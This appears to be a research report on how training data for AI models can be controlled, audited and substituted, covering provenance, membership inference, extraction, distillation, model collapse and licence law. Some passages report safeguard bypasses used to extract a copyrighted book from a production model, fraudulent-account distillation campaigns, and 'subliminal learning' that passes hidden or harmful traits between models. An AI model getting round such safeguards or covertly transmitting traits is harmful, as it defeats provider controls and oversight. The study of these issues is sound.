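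This seems right about registered works, and the problem extends to data that others have packaged and labelled. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, over 70% had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong.

But a developer can avoid most of this by recording where and when it got each file, without trying to work out who owns it. Owners could then search the record for their own work. The TRAIN Act, the federal bill that Giella describes, also relies on the owner to start the process. Keeping such records would still burden a hobbyist who adapts someone else's model, and AB 412 defines "developer" broadly enough to include one.

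Common standards could make such records easier to keep. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a set of labels for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. The C2PA standard covers individual files, for example by attaching a signed record of who made a picture and how they edited it. Both help an honest developer know what data it has. But an article loses its label when someone copies the text into a forum, and a signature can show that a record is unaltered but not that it was true when written.

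### China's limits on unlawful content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to use training data from lawful sources. Officials can require them to explain where the data came from, how much there is and how people labelled it.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, added numbers. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has taken the same approach since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider has to do the following:

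1. Take a sample from each source before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, the provider may not use that source.
2. Check the collected data again, with the same 5% limit.
3. Have people inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set. At least 96% must pass.
4. Use software, such as keyword filters and classifiers, to check at least 10% of the training set. At least 98% of that must pass.

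An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include attempts to undermine the socialist system or national unity, as well as discrimination and breaches of commercial confidentiality. The document also tells providers to keep records of what they collect and to respect robots.txt, which gives robots.txt more official backing than it has in the United States.

A sample of 4,000 documents is large enough to test the overall proportion of bad documents, even in a training set of billions. If 5% of the documents were bad, about 200 of the 4,000 would fail. The limit is 160, and the dataset would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of getting under it by luck.

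The same test is almost useless for rare material. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million documents would help someone make a biological weapon. A random sample of 4,000 has about a 4% chance of including one of them. The software check would probably cover about a hundred, but would flag them only if someone had designed it to. Even then the dataset would pass, because the rule only limits percentages. Percentage limits suit a government that cares about the general political character of the training data. To control hazardous data, it would need to replace them with a search for specific files.

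It is also unclear how much the data rules affect Chinese models. The same document requires providers to test the model's answers and to have it refuse certain questions, and developers can train for both without changing the pre-training data. A chatbot's silence about a political topic could therefore result from the data rules or from the rules on answers. Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, so China also relies partly on developers' own accounts. Still, China has shown that a state can require products to meet numerical data standards before launch, which neither the EU nor California has tried.

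### Membership inference

If a developer's account can't be trusted, a checker might test the model itself. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data. Models usually predict text they were trained on a little better than similar text they weren't, and the test uses this difference. The checker needs the text and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, but many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

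Researchers often score membership inference tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a dataset whose contents are known. Most did barely better than guessing. A large model usually sees each text only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on it. Many texts outside the training set also closely resemble ones inside it, which makes them hard to tell apart.

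Some earlier results had looked much better because the researchers compared old articles from the training set with articles written after training ended. A test can tell those apart by their dates and topics without revealing anything about the model.

Stronger tests compare the model with other models, some trained on the text in question and some not. Hayes and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The tests sometimes worked, but AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Training many comparison models at frontier scale would also be very expensive.

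Error rates like these are a serious problem when the developer didn't use most of the texts being tested. A hypothetical test might flag 20% of the texts a developer used and 5% of those it didn't. If the developer had used 100 of 10,000 documents, the test would flag 20 correctly and 495 wrongly. Zhang and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To measure how often a test wrongly flags a text, a checker would need to know how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without that text, and no such model exists.

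Maini and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, combined weak evidence from many documents to tell which parts of the Pile a model had trained on, with no false positives in their experiments. To use this method, the owner of the texts needs a second set of exactly the same kind that has never been published. A newspaper might use unpublished drafts, though these may differ from finished articles in ways that spoil the comparison.

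### Planted strings

An owner can get round the missing comparison by planning ahead. She generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in her published work as a "canary". Later she checks which of the strings the model assigns the highest probability. If the model never trained on her work, the canary has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. The canaries that Seiden and colleagues planted revealed which scrapers had visited a site, whereas this kind is used to test whether a model trained on the work.

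The false-alarm rate is therefore known in advance. Detection can still fail, because a model may not memorize a string it saw only once. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even with sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was only 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models memorize more. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, could reliably detect random codes in the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM if the codes had appeared at least 90 times in its training data.

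A newer method needs less repetition. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi and colleagues made several paraphrases of a dataset, each with a hidden statistical pattern, then published one and kept the others private. A model trained on the published version assigned it a higher probability than the private ones. This difference let the researchers detect datasets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens. The experiments were small-scale, and the test relied on evidence from the whole dataset, so a single short story might not be enough.

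Planting canary strings in hazardous data, as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend, would also let a cooperative developer search for the strings and delete any leaked files before training. But canaries can't help with the enormous amount of text already online without them, and routine dataset cleaning may remove the strings while leaving the rest of the text.

### Extracting memorised text

A checker who gets a model to reproduce a long passage word for word has much stronger evidence that the model was trained on it. A model is very unlikely to produce three hundred words of a novel by chance, so false positives are very rare. The checker needs the original text and access to the model, but doesn't always need the model's token probabilities.

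In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found more memorisation than many people expected. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce a 50-token passage at least half the time. They found much less memorisation of most other books.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial services that have safeguards against extraction. They recovered 95.8% of the same book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any, and about 4% from GPT-4.1.

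GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the 4% extracted doesn't mean that OpenAI used less of the book. Extraction misses most of what a developer used, and it works better on famous books that many websites quote. It also can't show which copy the developer had, so a passage from a book that the publisher refused to license might have come from a fan site. Court cases have sometimes revealed more, such as Meta's use of LibGen, but only after years of litigation.

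### Re-running part of the training

The most ambitious check looks at the training process instead of the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call it a proof of training data. It works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. It also records the code, the settings and the exact order of the data, and commits to the record in a way that makes later changes detectable.
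2. The developer shows that the initial parameters came from an agreed random process, so that the model can't have started with something it had already learned.
3. The checker picks some of the intervals between checkpoints and repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. If the record is true, each repeated interval should end very close to the next saved checkpoint.

Another test takes less compute. A model briefly retains the data it has just been trained on unusually well, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data listed just before it in the training record. The effect would be missing for any listed data that the developer didn't use.

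The methods Choi and colleagues tested caught every attack known from earlier research on verifying training. But their main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, so there is no measured error rate for a frontier run. They also say that small additions of data are hard to detect.

The checker needs everything the developer would least like to share, including the full training set, plus a good deal of compute. If a fraction f of the intervals are false and the checker repeats m of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

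P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

Repeating 20 intervals of a training run gives an 88% chance of exposing a false record if 10% of its intervals are false, but only an 18% chance if 1% are. If the run has 1,000 intervals, repeating 20 takes 2% of the original compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or well over a million hours on one H100 chip.

The same training run can also give different results on different chips, because chips round numbers slightly differently. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) describes software that fixes the order of the calculations so that different types of chip give exactly the same result, though it makes training slower. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to show anyone the data, but they are far from practical. In 2024 work by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters took 15 minutes.

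Reinforcement learning is even harder to check, because the record would have to include the model's attempts and their scores, and the checker would have to repeat the process that generated them.

### Showing that nothing else was used

Finding one memorised chapter in a model is enough to show that its developer used the book, but no number of failed tests can show that the developer left a dataset out, because the model may have learned from the data without keeping a recognisable trace. Most safety rules about data can only be checked by showing that something was left out. A developer that promises to exclude pathogen data, or to train only on a public trust's data, is making a claim about everything that went into the model.

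A checked training record comes closest to showing what a model was trained on, but it covers only the run that the developer declares. The developer might have trained the model further afterwards, or used a second, undeclared model to write some of the training data. To rule this out, a checker needs to know what all of the developer's chips were doing, so control over data depends on control over compute. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a system for monitoring chips might work. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they were training, the developer would have to account for each fingerprint with a training record, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large hidden cluster.

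Large amounts of hidden training data are much easier to detect from compute records than small amounts. By the usual formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on an extra trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12% of the compute for a run at the EU's threshold. Detailed chip logs should reveal that much extra compute, but rough estimates wouldn't, since the two methods that Erben and colleagues compared differed by a factor of about 1.4.

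A small hazardous dataset would be far harder to notice. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of threat-related text in their retraining tests. Training the same 200-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which a cluster of 20,000 H100s could do in about 45 seconds. Inspectors would need an almost complete record of the cluster's work to find such a short run. For this kind of data, relying on the logs of a trusted research environment is probably easier, because no one has to account for the rest of the model's training.

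## Can developers do without the controlled data? Synthetic data and distillation

A data owner has no leverage if the developer can train on something else, even if the owner has a legal right to refuse, a working block and an inspector to check compliance. Developers have four main ways to replace human data. A model can rewrite existing text, write new text, learn by trial on tasks that a program can check, or learn from the answers of another, usually stronger model (distillation). All four need some human data at the start, but the amount and kind differ a lot.

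### How soon public text runs out

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, later updated). It estimates that the part of the web Google indexes held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, though the true figure could be a quarter of that or four times as much. Perhaps 10–40% of this text is good enough for training, but training on that portion several times has roughly the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. After both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

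The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

The few public figures since then fit the trend. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 2.4 times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 the year before. At that rate, the largest training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in another two and a half years. But most leading American developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, and the ranges on the EU's disclosure form are too broad for outsiders to tell how close any of them is to the limit.

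Hausenloy and colleagues based their idea of "natural control points" on this forecast, but Villalobos and colleagues expect other sources of data to keep models growing. Training a compute-optimal model on the whole stock would also take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times California's threshold. A government relying on scarcity to slow development would have to wait until models were far larger than those it already regulates.

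Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold something like a quadrillion tokens of private text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be impractical, because ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly already generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, so machine-written text is plentiful, though its quality might be a problem.

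### Rewriting and generating text

A developer can have a model rewrite a web page in clear prose or as questions and answers, which requires the original page. The developer can also give the model a topic and ask for new text, such as something like a textbook chapter. This takes only a list of topics, but the facts in the chapter come from what the model learned earlier, mostly from human writing.

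*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewritten web text with generated textbooks by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. When a third of the text was rewritten and the rest was ordinary web text, models reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than web text alone, though one with a third eventually did better.

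The best share of rewritten text in the training data settled at around 30%. This figure may not apply to frontier models, because the larger models in the study tolerated less synthetic text. Rewriting is inexpensive, however, because a model with about 8 billion parameters produced training text about as good as larger models did. Developers can therefore use a free model that nobody can withhold from them.

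Developers have disclosed some use of synthetic text, but they rarely say how much. Microsoft's Phi models were an early example of training on generated textbooks. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that synthetic text particularly improves reasoning once extra web pages add little, but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge. Meta has described using synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pre-training and post-training.

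Rewriting alone doesn't overcome an owner's refusal to provide text, because a developer can't rewrite an article it doesn't have. But it lets the developer get more out of the text it already has, which lowers what it would pay for more text. It also makes unauthorised use harder to detect, since rewriting would probably remove any canary the owner had planted.

### Model collapse

A model trained only on another model's output tends to lose the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose one web page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease. If a model learned this proportion exactly and generated 1,000 pages, there would be a 37% chance that none of them mentioned the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those pages couldn't learn that the disease exists.

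Shumailov and colleagues named this effect "model collapse" in work published in 2023 and 2024, and showed that it gets worse over successive generations of models. If it were unavoidable, developers would keep needing fresh human text, and its owners would have lasting leverage.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models didn't collapse when researchers kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it, instead of replacing the old data with the new.

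A simple case shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average from n samples, and the first estimate has an error with variance v. If every later model sees only n samples from the one before, it inherits the earlier error and adds its own:

Variance after G generations, replacing the data = G × v

If the developer keeps everything, the newest batch is only 1/G of the data. Its own error then adds just v/G²:

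Variance after G generations, keeping the data = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

The first sum grows without limit, while the second never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to many kinds of statistical model.

Some other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same line of work for the claim that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. By contrast, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs cases where collapse is very fast without those assumptions.

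This disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and examines whether the mixture does worse than real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether errors keep growing when synthetic data is added to the real data. A frontier developer that has used most of the good public text is closer to the second situation. Kang and colleagues found no decline from rewritten text at the scales they studied, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. They tested only one generation of synthetic data.

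This is mostly bad news for data owners, because developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original human text, and the largest developers already have copies of it.

### Tasks that a program can check

Training in mathematics and programming depends least on new human data because a program can often check whether an answer is right. The developer needs a model that has learned the basics from human text, a supply of problems, and a way to check the answers, such as known solutions or software tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

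Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. In 64 attempts it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and each success is a correct worked solution that no person had to write. After training on such solutions, the model succeeds more often and can start on harder problems. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, which is why the human text in pre-training still matters.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics this way. Some narrower systems needed even less human data. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic attempts at geometry problems.

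The method is harder to apply to legal advice or a business plan, because no program can reliably judge either. Developers can have another model grade the answers, but they often still pay experts, through vendors such as Mercor, to write the marking schemes.

Laboratory measurements, clinical records and reports of current events are the hardest data to replace. A model can predict how a mutation will change a virus, but someone has to run an experiment to check the prediction. A model can also generate plausible patient records, but they won't reveal a side effect that nobody has recorded. Training on old news won't give a model the result of yesterday's election.

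Villalobos and colleagues think that models will probably have to learn from the real world, perhaps through their own experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. A developer could pay for experiments instead of asking a laboratory for its data, which would weaken the laboratory's bargaining position. But experiments would be slow and expensive, and a government can license and inspect a laboratory far more easily than it can find a copied file.

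### Distillation by competitors

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on the answers. The process needs human data only for pre-training the student and for the questions, and a model can write the questions too.

The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The labs mostly wanted examples of reasoning,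 programming and using software tools.

In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their AI model development.

Chinese commentators reject this account. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic later named. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check its counts.

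Even 151 million exchanges would replace only a small part of a model's training data. If each contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. "Core" therefore seems too strong if it refers to quantity. But the exchanges are worked examples of difficult tasks, which would otherwise take expert labour or a lot of reinforcement learning to produce. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

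Controlling only hazardous data may not stop a student from becoming more useful for dangerous biological or cyber work. In the same research, Anthropic found that this can happen even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because the student picks up the teacher's general reasoning ability but not the safeguards the provider built around it.

Hausenloy and colleagues also warned that models outside a regulatory scheme could generate the material that the scheme withholds. Even a regulated developer might be able to generate it with an internal version of its model that lacks the released version's safeguards. But a teacher model can pass on only what it has learned or can work out. If no model has trained on a set of unpublished measurements, nobody can get them by distillation.

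### Control by model providers

A developer that can train on outputs from Claude or GPT has less need to negotiate with the writers and experts whose work trained those models. The models' providers are now the ones who can refuse access. There are only a few providers of frontier models, compared with millions of publishers, and they can see who opens an account and what it is used for. They also control a continuing supply of new data rather than a fixed collection. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

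Providers can therefore refuse more effectively than most data owners, but labs can still get around their refusals. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Labs also buy saved conversations from resellers, bypassing the provider. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this trade as much harder to stop than direct attacks. A saved conversation is an ordinary file, so the copy problem applies to it as much as to a web page.

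Developers can also switch to a different teacher model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's most capable public model because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. No provider can refuse access to a model whose weights are already public, and the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

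The agencies advise providers to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. Altering answers could harm honest customers if a provider suspects the wrong account.

Distillation still requires chips, because a developer has to train the student model. Anthropic argues that extraction on this scale also needs advanced chips, and concludes that distillation is a reason to keep export controls. Anthropic has long supported those controls, but its argument is sound up to a point, because copied answers save a developer only some of its compute.

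### Whether restrictions carry over

Suppose a newspaper licenses its archive to one developer on the condition that no one else trains on it. That developer's model writes millions of summaries, and a second developer trains on them. It is unclear whether the newspaper could object to the second model.

The newspaper's licence binds only the first developer, which may have breached it by releasing the summaries. Copyright might help the newspaper, but only if the summaries repeat its wording. The first developer's terms of service may forbid training a competing model, and they bind a company that opened an account. A company that bought the summaries from a reseller may have no contract with the newspaper or the first developer. No court seems to have ruled that a model inherits the restrictions on the model whose output it was trained on.

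American developers are also in an awkward position to argue that it should. They defend training on other people's published work as fair use, and a distiller could make much the same argument about training on a chatbot's answers. Fake accounts and stolen payment cards are easier to condemn than distillation itself. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed Anthropic's accusations in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic had agreed to a settlement over pirated books months earlier.

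A legislature could specify that data restrictions carry over from one model to another, for example by extending limits on pathogen data to any model trained on a restricted model's output. Enforcing this would require a record of every model in the chain. The EU asks providers to name the models that produced their synthetic data on its disclosure form, which traces the chain back only one step. The form wouldn't cover machine-written text that developers collect by accident from the open web, which is usually unlabeled.

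### Subliminal learning

Provenance records may also be needed because inspecting synthetic data doesn't always reveal what it will teach. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues removed anything that referred to owls and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from one model to another through numbers.

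Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary English. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference still rose by 18 points. The effect varied a lot between animals, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

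The trait can also last through several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten models in succession, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers generated by the previous model. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 56% in the first student and 21% in the tenth. When the researchers removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth student never mentioned owls, though its internal activity still showed a trace of the trait. A behavioural test could therefore miss the trait if run under the wrong conditions.

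It's unclear how much this matters for real developers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when all of the model's parameters were trained, and largely disappeared when the opening instructions differed from those used in training. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the training instructions and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% for the untrained model. But some of the strongest results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain them all.

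The effect is also weaker between unrelated models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A few later experiments found transfer between different models through ordinary language, although in one of them the text still contained hints of the trait. For now, the risk seems greater for a developer that trains new models on the output of its own older ones than for a company that distills a competitor's model.

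A rule that only requires developers to filter synthetic data for bad content could miss such traits. Tracing the effect to particular training examples and removing them doesn't work reliably either, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). Gisler and colleagues suggest that recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly may still help. The record would have to name the base model as well as the finished product, because traits are more likely to transfer between models that share a base.

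### Where substitution defeats control

How far a refusal can hold back a developer depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Main substitutes | Does substitution defeat a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | Existing copies, similar pages, rewritten text | Mostly yes |
| Mathematics and code | Attempts that a program has checked | Yes, once the developer has a capable model |
| Expert answers and reasoning | Distillation, grading by models | Often, unless model providers also refuse |
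| News | Other outlets covering the same events | Yes for a single outlet, no if nearly all refuse |
| Clinical records | Records from other hospitals | Only if another holder agrees |
| Unpublished laboratory measurements | New experiments | No, unless the developer can repeat the work |

This pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain frontier development by controlling data. Software skill, which makes a model good at attacking computer networks, is among the easiest abilities to build without new human data. General reasoning is nearly as hard to restrict. Refusing developers access to data has more effect on what models learn about the physical world, including what they could learn from the pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to protect.

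A secure research environment can keep the data files from leaving, but distillation could still transfer some of what a model trained there has learned to anyone allowed to question it at length. A ban on exporting the model's weights wouldn't prevent this, so the operator would also have to control who can use the model and what they can do with its answers.

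## Can a data licence carry safety conditions?

When a developer does need an owner's data, the owner can ask for safety conditions in the licence as well as money. These conditions could cover how the developer tests its models, protects them and lets people use them. They would be harder to enforce than a fee, because most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people other than the owner, and courts mainly compensate an owner for its own losses.

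### What the terms might say

A publisher could ask for four kinds of safety term in return for its archive:

| Term | What the developer would promise | How the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | An independent evaluator tests each model trained on the archive before release | Ask for the evaluator's certificate |
| Incident reports | The owner hears of any serious incident within a fixed time | Compare the reports with press coverage and regulators' records |
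| Protection of model weights | The developer meets a named security standard | Commission a security audit |
| Barred uses | Users may not, for example, write malware with the model | Hardly at all without the developer's usage records |

Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) already let people use and adapt a model while forbidding particular uses, such as spreading disinformation or writing malware. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and apparently 12.1% of those licences were RAILs or similar. An earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), found the share rising from almost nothing to over 20% in 18 months, so growth may have stalled, though the samples differ. Few people can tell whether users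 obey these licences, and McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking this as "severely lacking".

RAILs usually cover finished models, but *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed adding similar clauses to data licences. It also suggested that contributors, such as Wikipedia's editors, could vote on the terms.

Some Indigenous communities decide case by case who may use their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of labelled Māori-language speech. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, requires users to respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. This works partly because Te Hiku holds the recordings and can refuse to share them.

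Share-alike licences, also called copyleft, require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence for open-source code whose duties would extend to generative models trained on the code. A safety version could require testing of every model trained on a dataset and every model built from those models. But copyleft duties usually start when someone distributes the work, so the licence would need special wording to cover a model that its developer runs only on its own servers.

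None of the publicly reported training deals from 2025 or 2026 seems to require safety tests or incident reports. Most of these contracts are confidential, so such terms could exist without outsiders knowing. Data owners do negotiate limits on how AI companies operate when those limits protect their income. In October 2025, for example, Universal Music Group settled a lawsuit against Udio, a music generator, and agreed to license recordings for a new service that would keep users' songs inside the platform.

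### Conditions and covenants

American copyright law divides licence terms into conditions and covenants. A condition, in this narrower sense, limits the permission itself, so a licensee that breaks it is copying without permission, which is infringement. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. Infringement can cost a developer up to $150,000 per work, while contract damages normally cover only what the owner lost.

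The main case an owner has won on this point is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran an open-source project for controlling model trains. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and the required notices. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users kept those notices and described their changes. A trial judge treated these terms as covenants, but the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled that "provided that" created conditions. Jacobsen could therefore sue for infringement, even though he had given the software away. Even so, the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction, and Katzer eventually settled for $100,000.

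Two years later, *MDY v. Blizzard* reached the opposite result on the licence terms. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned such programs in its terms of use. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, held that the ban was a covenant. The court said that breaching a term counts as infringement only if the term has some connection to a right that copyright gives the owner, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence. Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law on bypassing technical protections.

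A promise to test a model looks more like Blizzard's ban than Jacobsen's notices, because copyright doesn't give a newspaper any right over how a developer tests software. The breach may also come long after the copying, as when a developer copies the archive with permission in January and releases an untested model in September. American courts usually treat the end of a licence as affecting only later conduct. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court in Milan took a stricter view of one open-source licence, holding that a breach removed the permission retroactively and made commercial distribution an infringement.

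The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that a licensee that keeps using a work without paying may well infringe copyright, because payment is so closely tied to commercial copyright licences. A data owner may therefore have a stronger remedy when a licensee fails to pay than when it skips a required safety test.

Careful drafting could help somewhat. The licence could permit copying only for a training run that an outside evaluator has already agreed to test. A developer that copied the archive before an evaluator agreed would then have copied it without permission. A court following *MDY* might still decide that testing has too little to do with copying. Limits on where the developer may store the files are probably safer because they directly concern copies, but they protect only the archive, not the model's weights.

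All of this assumes that the developer needed permission to train on the data. If training on a lawful copy is fair use, no licence condition can make it an infringement, and the owner can rely only on its contract.

### Misuse, pre-emption and strangers to the contract

Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, an owner that uses its copyright to control things the copyright doesn't cover can temporarily lose the power to enforce it. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company had barred its licensees from writing competing programs for 99 years. An appeals court refused to enforce the company's copyright, even against a copier that had never agreed to that clause.

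A duty to test models trained on the archive is unlikely to count as misuse, since it doesn't restrict competition. Forbidding the developer to buy data from publishers with weaker safety terms would be riskier.

Contract claims can also fail because federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The lyrics website Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use, and in 2022 an appeals court held that federal law pre-empted the claim. Other courts have been more willing to uphold contract claims, but a bare promise not to copy public text is vulnerable. A promise to test a model is much less so. Copyright includes no right to demand testing, which makes testing a weak licence condition but helps it survive as an ordinary contractual promise.

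A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If the developer publishes its weights and another company removes the model's safeguards, the archive's owner has no agreement with that company. The licence can require the developer to pass the terms on, but this often fails in open-source AI. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. Share-alike terms were kept throughout in only 4.7% of the relevant chains. Licences written for AI models, which often bar harmful uses, were kept from model to application 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence had dropped it.

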